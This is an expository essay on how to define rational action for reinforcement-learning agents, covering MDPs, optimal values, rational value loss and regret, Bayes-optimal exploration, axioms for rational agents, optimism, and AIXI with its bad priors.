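# Defining rational action for an agent that maximises reward

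## Rewards, policies and values: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn what to do from rewards, which are numbers they receive after acting that indicate how well things are going. The agent may be a backgammon program, the controller of a robot arm or a language model. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and the usual ideal is a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, that does this best on average. Rational action is hard to define for such an agent because this ideal applies to the whole policy, while people want to call a single action rational or mistaken. Researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions to connect the two. Cognitive science does not supply an agreed definition either. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, observes that rationality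 is among that field's most central concepts and also among its least well defined.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018) present it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each time step, the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and a new state s′, with probabilities p(s′,r|s,a) that depend only on the current state and action. This condition, the Markov property, requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office and has two states, battery high and battery low. With a low battery, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge.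 Searching may run the battery flat, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward from a given moment on. For a task that ends, a plain sum will do. For a task that may go on forever the sum can be infinite, and the usual remedy is to discount later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ below 1, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ) rather than infinity. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that discounting also makes early rewards count for more, so the agent has a reason to hurry. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can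 also read 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

Changing the discount factor γ alone can change which action is best. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, and going right, which gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. Left is better when γ is 0, right is better when γ is 0.9, and the two are equally good when γ is 0.5. So we can't call an action rational or irrational until we have defined the return, including the value of γ.

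### Policies and their values

A policy π gives, for each state, the probability π(a|s) of each action. Two functions measure how well it does. Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. Qπ(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The action a need not be one that π would ever choose, and this makes Qπ useful for comparing alternatives. The Bellman equations tie the two functions together:

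Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Qπ(s,a)

Qπ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) Vπ(s′)

The value of a state is the average value of its actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. The value of an action is its average immediate reward, r(s,a), plus the average discounted value of the states it may lead to.

One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. Two policies may fail to compare in this way, since each may do better somewhere. All the same, every finite MDP has at least one policy that is at least as good as all the others, and this is an optimal policy. There may be several, but they share the same values, V* and Q*. Q*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The equations for it are those above with one change, a maximum over actions where there was an average:

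V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a)

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

An agent that had the table of Q* values would not need to plan ahead. It could follow an optimal policy by choosing an action with the highest value in each state, because the values already include the effect of everything that may follow. Q* therefore lets us evaluate single actions instead of whole policies.

Another of the textbook's examples, a grid of 25 cells with γ = 0.9, shows how much a state's value depends on the agent's later actions. Any action in one special cell earns a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the edge of the grid. Bumping into the edge earns a reward of −1. The special cell has a value of 8.8 if the agent moves at random, which is less than the immediate reward, and 24.4 if it acts optimally. Since the immediate reward is the same in both cases, the whole difference comes from what the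 agent does next.

Q* can also be well defined even when nobody knows what it is. Sutton and Barto warn that solving the equations outright requires an accurate model of the environment, enough computing power to finish the calculation, and states that have the Markov property. In practice, they say, at least one of these is usually missing. For backgammon, only the computing power is missing. The game has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated in 2018 that the fastest computers of the time would take thousands of years to solve the equations.

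Often the agent does not see the state. A robot in a maze has only the view in front of it, and identical doors may appear in several places. This case is modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment still moves from state to state as in an MDP, but the agent receives only an observation, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. A policy that uses only the latest observation will generally do worse than one that uses the whole history of observations and actions. If the agent knows the probabilities of the model, it can compress that history into a belief state, which gives a probability to each state the environment may be in, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The belief state keeps everything in the history that matters for acting well. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the same equations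 apply. An action can now have value solely because it reveals where the agent is. Computing an exact solution is, in Murphy's words, "wildly intractable".

### Stop or go on

The central difficulty appears even in a problem with two decisions and none of these complications. At A, the agent can stop for a reward of 5 or continue to B for no immediate reward. At B, it can take a careful action for a reward of 10 or a careless action for a reward of 0, and then the problem ends. Nothing in the environment is random, the agent sees everything, and γ is 1.

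To find Q*, one works backwards from B. The careful action there is worth 10 and the careless one 0, so the highest value available at B is 10. Going on from A brings 0 immediately and then this 10, while stopping brings 5. An optimal policy therefore goes on at A and takes the careful action at B.

Suppose now that the agent's own policy is careful at B only 30% of the time. Its training may have ended too early, or it may still pick some actions at random to explore. For this agent, B is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Going on from A is therefore also worth 3, while stopping is still worth 5.

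| State and action | Q* | Qπ (careful at B 30% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| A: stop | 5 | 5 |
| A: go on | 10 | 3 |
| B: careful | 10 | 10 |
| B: careless | 0 | 0 |

The best action at A is to go on according to Q* and to stop according to Qπ. Both columns are correct, because Q* gives the value of going on if the agent then plays B as well as possible, while Qπ gives its value given how this agent actually plays B. The columns agree at B because nothing comes afterwards. They would also favour the same action at A for any agent that was careful more than half the time, since going on is worth 10p, where p is the probability that the agent is careful, and 10p exceeds 5 when p exceeds one half.

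### What a definition has to settle

Defining rational action for such an agent involves three choices, and the easiest to overlook is what to judge. A critic could judge a single action, such as stopping at A. A critic could instead judge the whole policy. A policy that stops at A earns 5, one that goes on and is then careful 30% of the time earns 3 on average, and the best earns 10, so policies can be compared without asking which action was at fault. A critic could also judge the program. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, from the program that computes this mapping on a given machine. Designers control only the program. If no program the machine can run would do better at B, it is hard to see who could be blamed for carelessness there.

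Judging a policy by its results can lead to a very different verdict from judging the action it chooses in each situation. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon played with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto think it may have chosen badly in a large fraction of all positions, specifically those that never come up in games against experts.

A definition must also specify whose information counts. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) compare an action with the best one under the true values of the environment in which the agent operates, whether or not the agent could know them. They call this perspective objective and contrast it with subjective expected utility, under which an agent may be rational relative to its beliefs even though its action is in fact inferior. Suppose the agent at A thinks there is only a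 40% chance that care at B yields 10, and expects nothing from B otherwise. Given these beliefs, going on is worth 4, and the agent is right to stop. Under the true Q*, stopping is worth 5 less than going on, and this shortfall measures the action's loss. Information in this sense is different from ability, since a person can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

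In a sequence of choices, unlike a one-off choice, an action's value also depends on what we assume the agent will do later, and the two columns of the table differ only in this assumption. The advice to go on assumes that the agent will be careful at B, and an agent that follows it while still careless loses 2 on average. The advice to stop is sound for the agent as it is, but it treats the agent's carelessness as part of the environment, like the rewards, even though the carelessness is the agent's own doing and may be correctable.

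### Perfect rationality, with reward for utility

In the classical account of rational choice, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, formalised this idea. Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired from the environment. The expectation is based on the agent's own beliefs, so perfect rationality does not require omniscience.

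This account judges each action separately, by the information the agent has at the time. It does not cover what the agent does later. In the example, that omission makes no difference for an agent that is perfectly rational at every instant, because it would be careful at B as well, and the two columns of the table would be the same. The omission matters for agents that are not perfectly rational. Russell and Subramanian point out that no agent is perfectly rational outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. They propose a different standard, bounded optimality, which an agent meets by running the best program its machine can run.

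Reinforcement learning adopts the classical account, with reward in place of utility. Murphy notes that choosing a policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards is an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. The return, which is the sum of the rewards, corresponds to the utility of a whole course of events. Economists usually take utility to represent preferences that a person already has, but in reinforcement learning a designer commonly writes the reward, and may write it badly. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces as well as for winning, and might find a way to capture pieces even if it loses the game. Such a program could be perfectly rational given its reward, and the mistake would be its designer's. The practice rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that one can think of all goals and purposes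 as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. In Murphy's view, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

Even when the reward is specified, the word "rational" has no agreed meaning. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys its use in artificial intelligence, economics, philosophy and psychology, and finds no unified definition of a rational agent and none that suits every purpose. Economists require consistent preferences and the maximisation of utility, philosophers require justified beliefs and actions, and psychologists still disagree about whether human rules of thumb are errors or sensible ways to save effort. Within artificial intelligence, the survey follows Russell in listing four goals: perfect rationality, bounded optimality, calculative rationality and bounded rationality. Calculative rationality requires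 only that the agent eventually reach the right choice, perhaps too late to use it. Bounded rationality is Herbert Simon's idea that an agent with limited time and knowledge settles for the first option that is good enough. The survey also describes behaviour that looks irrational but is useful, such as the random actions a learning agent takes to explore.

Some of this disagreement arises only because disciplines use one word for different things, but some remains even when the subject is as narrow as it can be. In the survey's comparison, an action is irrational in artificial intelligence if it does not maximise expected utility. By that criterion, even with every probability known and the rewards undisputed, stopping at A is irrational if the agent will be careful at B, and going on is irrational if the agent will behave at B as it usually does.

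## Judging an action by what an optimal policy would do

The most demanding way to judge a single action is to compare it with what an optimal policy would do in the same state. On this view, an action is rational exactly when no other action available in that state has a higher Q*. The agent at A should therefore go on, however careless it will be at B. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) examines when agents that maximise reward under a survival constraint will seek risks, and it assumes that rational agents follow optimal policies and choose actions by their Q values. Qian and colleagues use this assumption as a standard and measure how far an agent falls short of it.

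### Perfectly rational actions and their losses

Qian and colleagues consider an undiscounted MDP that lasts H steps. They distinguish the training environment from the deployment environment, where the trained agent is used, because the transition probabilities and starting states may differ between the two. An agent can learn values that are correct for training but wrong for deployment, so their standard uses the Q* of the deployment environment.

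They call an action in state s perfectly rational if it comes from a policy that maximises the expected Q* in that state. When the agent may use any policy at all, such a policy chooses only among the actions with the highest Q*, and the condition is simply

Q*(s,a) = maxₐ′ Q*(s,a′)

The paper's abstract adds that the action maximises the true value function "in the steepest direction". The phrase comes from gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes a model's parameters in the direction that improves the objective fastest. The formal definition includes only the maximum, with no mention of direction.

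The rational value loss of an action, or loss for short, is the amount by which it falls short of this maximum:

loss(s,a) = maxₐ′ Q*(s,a′) − Q*(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the action is perfectly rational. In the example, being careless at B has a loss of 10, twice that of stopping at A. Researchers who study how fast agents learn also use this quantity, which *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) calls the suboptimality gap.

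To judge a whole policy, Qian and colleagues take the expected loss at each step and add up the H steps. They call the total the expected rational value risk:

risk(π) = Σₜ E[maxₐ Q*(sₜ,a) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)]

The expectation is over the states that the policy reaches in deployment. Bad choices in states the agent never reaches, like those TD-Gammon is suspected of making, add nothing to it. The true values in deployment are usually unknown, so Qian and colleagues estimate the risk from training episodes and bound the error.

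### Loss and advantage

Reinforcement learning already had a measure for comparing single actions, the advantage function:

Aπ(s,a) = Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s)

The advantage function measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state, and many training algorithms use it to decide which actions to make more likely. Qian and colleagues stress that the loss instead compares an action with the perfectly rational one.

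The two measures also use different values, Qπ for the advantage and Q* for the loss, and in the example this matters more. Here are both for the agent that goes on at A and is careful at B 30% of the time:

| State and action | Advantage | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: stop | +2 | 5 |
| A: go on | 0 | 0 |
| B: careful | +7 | 0 |
| B: careless | −3 | 10 |

At A, the two measures rank different actions first. Stopping has an advantage of 2 for this agent but a loss of 5. At B, both measures rank care first.

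The advantage function can't measure how rational a policy is overall, because the advantages of a policy's own choices always average to zero. At B the average is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × (−3) = 0, and it would also be zero for an agent that was always careful or always careless. The average loss at B, by contrast, is 7 for this agent, 0 for the careful one and 10 for the careless one.

If the policy is optimal, Qπ and Q* are the same, and an action's advantage is its loss with the sign reversed. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) accordingly calls V* − Q* the "optimal-advantage loss".

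### Why the losses add up to regret

A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible expected return and its own, and it equals the sum of the expected losses of the policy's actions along its own path. At each moment, the best total the agent can still expect is the reward it has already collected plus the V* of its current state. This total starts at V*(s₁) and ends as the return the agent earned. Each action lowers it, on average, by exactly that action's loss, so the expected losses add up to the difference between V*(s₁) and the policy's expected return.

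The algebra is short. Q*(sₜ,aₜ) equals the expected reward of the action plus the expected V* of the next state, so the expected loss at step t is

E[V*(sₜ)] − E[rₜ] − E[V*(sₜ₊₁)]

Now add these expressions for all steps from 1 to H. The term E[V*(s₂)] appears with a minus sign at step 1 and a plus sign at step 2, so it cancels, and so does every later term of this kind. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. V* is zero after the last step, so what remains is

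Σₜ E[loss(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[V*(s₁)] − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

The right-hand side is the regret. The same cancellation works with a discount factor if we multiply the loss at step t by γᵗ⁻¹. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the discounted version for any two policies, known as the performance difference lemma. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002).

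The example bears the identity out:

| Policy | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B | Regret | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on, then careful 30% of the time | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Stop | 5 | 0 (never reached) | 5 | 5 |
| Go on, then always careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The agent in the top row makes no mistake on its first move but does worse overall than the agent that stops, whose only move is a mistake. The loss on the first move is only a lower bound on how far an agent falls short of the optimum on average. No loss is negative, so later actions can't make up for an earlier loss. An agent that begins with a loss of 5 must therefore fall at least 5 short on average, while one that begins with a loss of 0 may still fall short by any amount.

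By the same identity, if an agent may use any policy, Qian and colleagues' expected rational value risk equals the regret of the policy it follows in deployment. They contrast their approach with research on regret, on the grounds that an agent may have learned the optimal values perfectly and still fail to take the best actions in deployment. But the regret of the policy followed in deployment includes that failure too. Their work is distinctive because it measures this regret in deployment and breaks it down into single actions.

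The equality holds only if the agent may use any policy. Suppose that under every available policy, the agent is careful at B at most 30% of the time. Its best available policy is then to stop at A, which has zero regret relative to the policies it could have followed. V* − Q* still gives stopping a loss of 5, because Q* assumes the agent would be more careful at B than any available policy allows.

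### What is local about the standard

Qian and colleagues call their perspective "local and immediate". They consider an individual action rational if it is optimal at the time, and they do not expect a rational agent to survey the whole landscape or anticipate the future. Their paper does not cover a "global and long-term" view of rationality.

The standard is local in the sense that it applies to one action in one state, regardless of how the agent got there. An agent whose last action lost half the reward it could have earned may still act perfectly rationally from then on, because each later action is compared only with the alternatives that remain. This is also why the losses from each action can add up to the regret without counting any mistake twice.

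"Immediate" is misleading because Q* includes every reward that may follow under optimal play. At A, an agent that ignored the future would stop, choosing a reward of 5 over a reward of 0. Under the standard, that choice has a loss of 5. The standard would be literally immediate only with a discount factor of 0.

Qian and colleagues place no requirement on how the agent thinks. It may arrive at the right action by planning ahead, by looking it up in a table, or by luck. The values an observer uses to judge the action reflect its later consequences, but the agent itself needs no foresight.

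### When several actions are rational

A state may have more than one perfectly rational action. If the reward for stopping at A were 10 instead of 5, stopping and going on would both have a Q* of 10 and a loss of 0, so the agent could choose between them at random. *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) deals with ties by defining the set of optimal actions in each state. An action has a gap of zero if and only if it belongs to this set. The tied actions have the same Q*, so an action's loss is the same whichever of them we compare it with.

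The two actions are tied only for an agent that will play optimally afterwards. The agent that is careful 30% of the time would get 10 by stopping but still only 3 on average by going on, so it has good reason to prefer stopping, even though the two actions count as "equally rational".

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that a perfectly rational agent treats two actions as equal if their expected utilities are equal, even when their variances are very different. Choosing a certain reward of 10 or an even chance of 0 or 20 would be equally rational.

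An action is irrational even if it falls only slightly short of the optimum. If stopping earned a reward of 9.99 and the best alternative earned 10, stopping would be irrational, with a loss of 0.01. The size of the loss is usually more informative than the verdict, since a policy could choose irrationally at each of a hundred steps, lose 0.01 each time, and end up only 1 short of the optimum.

### Credit for care that never comes

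One objection to the standard is that it approves of actions whose value depends on the agent later doing things it will not do. Going on at A has a loss of 0 even for the agent that is careful at B only 30% of the time. It seems odd to call the action perfectly rational when anyone who knew the agent would advise against it.

A defender can reply that the standard counts the carelessness at B, where it happens, and that the total loss of 7 is correct. This is also the more useful diagnosis for someone who can change the agent, because teaching it to be careful at B would raise its return from 3 to 10, while teaching it to stop at A would raise it only to 5.

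The reply works for diagnosing an agent's mistakes but not for advising how to correct them. Take the agent that stops at A and would be careful at B only 30% of the time if it got there. Its only visible mistake is stopping, which loses 5. A trainer who corrects only this mistake removes that loss but introduces an expected loss of 7 at B, so the agent's return falls from 5 to 3. A trainer can avoid this by first teaching the agent to be careful at B. The return stays at 5 while the agent still stops at A, but correcting that choice then raises it to 10. In general, correcting an action by Q* is safe once every later decision is optimal, because Qπ and Q* then give that action the same value.

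The performance difference lemma also gives a second breakdown of the same regret, which divides it differently among the decisions. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* uses this version, which follows the optimal policy's path and adds up the advantages of the optimal actions under the agent's own Qπ. For the agent that stops, the optimal path runs through A and B. Going on at A has an advantage of 3 − 5 = −2, and being careful at B has an advantage of 10 − 3 = 7. The sum is 5, the same regret as before.

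In this version, stopping at A reduces the agent's regret by 2, and all of the blame falls on carelessness at B, a state the agent never reaches. In the version with Q*, all of the blame falls on stopping. Both accounts are correct, so regret alone doesn't determine which action was the mistake. We can defend stopping only by judging the agent's actions by Qπ. A policy that passes this test at every step is ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows it.

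### Blame for facts the agent could not know

An agent can also fail this standard because of facts it had no way to know. Suppose it can open a left door that always yields 10, open a right door that always yields 0, or take a box that always yields 6. The agent knows what the box yields, but it does not know which door yields the 10 and considers the two equally likely. Given what it knows, each door has an expected reward of 5, so if it chooses only once, it should take the box.

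Under the true Q*, opening the left door is the only rational action. Choosing the box has a loss of 4, and opening the right door has a loss of 10. An agent that opens the left door on a lucky guess therefore counts as perfectly rational, while the agent that weighed its information correctly does not.

This departs from the usual view in the field. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes subjective expected utility as "the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning". Qian and colleagues are not entirely consistent. Their introduction calls a move rational if it is optimal given all the information available at the time, but their formal definition omits this condition, which taking the box meets.

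Qian and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an objective standard based on behaviour. The first is that examining what goes on inside the agent may be intractable, because modern systems such as large language models learn from huge amounts of data in a process that is mostly a black box. The second is that behaviour is what affects people. In a summary for general readers, they mention robots, autonomous vehicles and financial trading systems, and say that they want to understand how such agents will behave in society. A pedestrian in front of an autonomous car, for example, has much more interest in whether it brakes than in whether its beliefs justified not braking.

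The practical reason is the weaker of the two. An observer who can't read the agent's beliefs may also be unable to find the true Q* in deployment, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not directly accessible. One can compute Q* exactly in a small simulated environment, but not on a public road. The argument from effects on other people is stronger, but only if we take "irrational" to mean "worse than the best possible action" and not as a criticism of the agent's reasoning.

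An objective standard is also clearly useful when the same choice recurs, because it shows how much an agent loses by never finding out which option is best. If the agent with the doors and the box sees the result of each choice, opening a door the first time loses it either 0 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 5. Either result reveals where the 10 is, so it loses nothing afterwards. If it takes the box, it loses 4 every time. After two rounds, an agent that always takes the box has lost 8, while one that opened a door first has lost 5 on average.

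Research on learning algorithms uses the losses in this way. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any learning algorithm, the expected regret over all episodes equals the expected value of a sum over every state, step and action, where each term is the gap multiplied by the number of times the agent takes that action there. The aim is for actions that lose reward to become rare. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that one algorithm can keep regret growing only logarithmically with the number of steps, and they prove that such growth is in general unavoidable. A learner therefore can't avoid losses from the start, so its regret is more useful for measuring how quickly it learns than for judging its early choices.

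The objection holds for a single choice. A loss of 4 for taking the box does not show whether the agent reasoned badly or merely lacked a fact, because an agent that knew where the 10 was and still took the box would have the same loss. To tell these two agents apart, we have to compare each one's choice with the Bayes-optimal action, which is the best choice given what that agent had reason to believe.

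## Judging an action by what the agent could know

An action is Bayes-optimal if it belongs to a policy that maximises expected return under the agent's own probabilities over possible environments. By this standard, the agent that chose only once between the doors and the box was right to take the box. If an agent will choose again, taking a less familiar option can be Bayes-optimal, because the agent can use what it learns from one action to choose the next. Its probabilities determine how much that information is worth.

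### Uncertainty as part of the state

Let w(ν) be the probability the agent gives to environment ν, and Vπ(ν) the expected return of policy π in that environment. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises the weighted average

Σ w(ν) Vπ(ν), summed over all environments ν

The agent does not know at the start which environment it is in, so it needs a single policy for all of them. That policy can still respond to what the agent observes. After each observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weight of each environment. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the observation in that environment, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

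An unknown environment is a special case of a POMDP. The hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment, which never changes, and the belief state is the agent's current set of weights on the possible environments. As in any POMDP, the value of an action includes the benefit of whatever it reveals, so the agent doesn't need a separate rule for when to explore.

### A choice with two pulls

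Suppose an agent has two pulls on a slot machine with two arms. The known arm always pays 0.6. The unknown arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. One pull of the unknown arm reveals which it pays.

| Plan | Return if the unknown arm pays 1 | Return if it pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Known arm, then unknown arm | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
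| Unknown arm, then whichever is better | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The Bayes-optimal plan is to try the unknown arm first. Its expected reward on that pull is 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the known arm gives. But trying it raises the expected reward of the second pull from 0.6 to 0.8, because the agent can pull the unknown arm again if it gave 1 and otherwise switch to the known arm for 0.6. With only one pull left, the information would be useless and the known arm would be better. With N pulls, trying the unknown arm first is better if the probability that it gives 1 is above 3/(2N+3), which is 60% for one pull, 43% for two and 13% for ten.

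If the unknown arm pays 0, trying it has a loss of 0.6 by the true Q*, even though the agent reasoned correctly. Averaged over both possibilities, this plan earns 0.3 less than an agent that knew what the arm pays, while pulling the known arm twice earns 0.4 less. A Bayes-optimal policy always has the lowest average regret, because the informed agent's return is the same whichever policy we compare with it.

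However, averaging the true losses of each arm leads the agent to choose the wrong first pull. The unknown arm has a loss of 0 or 0.6, an average of 0.3. The known arm has a loss of 0.4 if the unknown arm pays 1 and no loss otherwise, an average of 0.2. The known arm seems better only because the true Q* assumes an optimal second pull, and the agent can't be sure of making one unless it has tried the unknown arm. Using Q* caused a similar error with the careless agent, because it assumed care that the agent would never take.

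### Why a rational agent should have probabilities

All this assumes that the agent has probabilities. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that an agent with consistent preferences must at least act as if it had them. The paper takes the rewards as given and derives the probabilities from the agent's choices.

In their setting, the agent is about to observe one of m outcomes, and someone offers it a contract that pays x₁ if the first outcome occurs, x₂ if the second occurs, and so on. Some payments may be negative. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent strictly rational if it satisfies four axioms:

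1. It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. A contract is acceptable exactly when the opposite contract, with the sign of every payment reversed, is rejectable.
3. If two contracts are acceptable, so is any sum of positive multiples of them.
4. It accepts any contract that is certain to make a profit, and does not find it rejectable.

It follows that there are probabilities p₁, …, pₘ such that the agent accepts a contract if Σ pᵢxᵢ is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative.

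The proof is geometric and treats each contract as a point in a space with one axis per outcome. The third axiom makes the acceptable contracts form a convex cone, and the second makes the rejectable ones its mirror image through the origin. The first axiom requires the two sets to together cover the whole space, so the boundary between them has to be a flat plane through the origin. The numbers pᵢ give the direction perpendicular to this plane. The fourth axiom ensures that none of them is negative, and we can scale them to add up to 1.

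A choice between two plans is also a contract. Trying the unknown arm first, instead of pulling the known arm twice, gains 0.8 if the unknown arm yields 1 and loses 0.6 if it yields 0. An agent that accepts this contract acts as if the chance that the arm yields 1 were at least 43%. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to longer problems by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision made at the start. They also derive Bayes' rule, using bets on two horse races. Once the first race is over, a bet on the second is equivalent to a bet on both that pays nothing unless the first race ended as it did. An agent's preferences over bets on both races, if consistent, therefore already determine its preferences over bets on the second once the first result is known.

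The argument depends heavily on the first axiom, which requires the agent to have an opinion about every possible contract. A cleaning robot has only one contract, which rewards it for collecting dust and penalises it for falling down the stairs. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent with a single task may need only rough beliefs, just as a person choosing between two equally good pizza companies needs only an idea of which is more often on time. The axioms also don't determine which probabilities the agent should have. An agent that was 99% sure, for no reason, that the unknown arm yields 0 could satisfy all four axioms.

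### Random exploration and optimism

Many learning agents explore by acting at random. An epsilon-greedy agent, for example, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently considers best. *Exploration Potential* (2016) notes that the leading deep reinforcement learning systems of the time relied on this method and calls it a poor exploration strategy.

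The strict axioms rule out epsilon-greedy exploration. A strictly rational agent always takes an action that maximises expected return under its beliefs, so it can choose at random only between tied actions. If exploring is worthwhile, the action's expected return already includes that benefit, and the agent will explore deliberately. In the example, an epsilon-greedy agent that had just seen the unknown arm pay 0 would still sometimes pull it again, losing 0.6 and learning nothing.

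Sunehag and Hutter also object to phases of pure exploration, in which an agent tries whatever it is most uncertain about. If one option is sure to return between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the agent has no reason to investigate the first, since its best case is worse than the second's worst case. Yet some algorithms would try the first option because its range is wider.

The strict axioms suit an agent that can plan for its whole life, but real agents usually can't. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards matter for about 100,000 steps ahead, far more than a program can simulate before each move. If an agent will play a thousand games of Pac-Man but plans for only one, it will place little value on learning anything for the later games. One such agent was made to take some random moves to compensate for this.

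Sunehag and Hutter propose optimism instead, and loosen the axioms to allow it. An agent that rejects a contract must still accept the opposite one, but it may now accept both. It must still reject sure losses, and any sum of positive multiples of contracts it rejects. An agent that satisfies these weaker axioms acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted any contract that at least one of them made favourable. It chooses the policy with the highest expected return, judging each policy by the distribution in the set most favourable to it.

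Suppose the agent with two pulls looks only one pull ahead. If it assigns a single probability of 50% to the unknown arm paying 1, it chooses the known arm both times and never learns what the unknown arm pays. If it instead considers every probability from 30% to 70% reasonable and is optimistic, it values the unknown arm at 0.7 and tries it. If the arm pays 0, it is then worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so the agent switches to the known arm.

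Accepting both sides of a bet is normally a sign of irrationality. Our optimist would accept a contract that pays 0.9 if the unknown arm pays 1 and loses 1.1 if it doesn't, and it would also accept the contract with the two payoffs swapped. Together the contracts lose 0.2 whatever happens. Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent acting in sequence does not take on several bets at once, and that it may have to accept a bet to see the outcome at all. This reply is convincing when the agent will have many chances to use what it learns, but it offers little support for optimism about a one-time choice.

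### AIXI

An agent that knows nothing about its environment still has to decide which environments to consider and how likely each one is. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It weights each one by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected return under these weights. *AIXIjs*, a web presentation of AIXI and related agents, describes them as attempts to define what rational behaviour would be "if computation weren't an issue".

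AIXI is the limiting case of the Bayesian standard, with the widest range of environments and no limit on planning. Sunehag and Hutter show that the strict axioms lead to agents of this general form, though the axioms do not require the preference for short programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments under these weights, but another agent may do better in any particular environment. The same average is used as a measure of machine intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Neither the weights nor AIXI's actions are computable, as *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) points out, so AIXI can serve only as an ideal.

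### Bad priors

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine that runs it. For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run, because it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no similar guarantee, because a bad choice of machine gives it a bad prior (bad initial weights), from which it may never recover.

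Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Now give this environment a weight 1/ε times that of the ordinary mixture of environments, where ε is a small number. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deviating from π has an expected return of at most

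ε/(1+ε)

because the agent expects nothing in the hell environment, and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, which has only this share of the weight. If following π is worth more than ε, the agent follows it. With ε = 0.01, any policy that earns more than one hundredth of the maximum is enough to keep the agent obedient.

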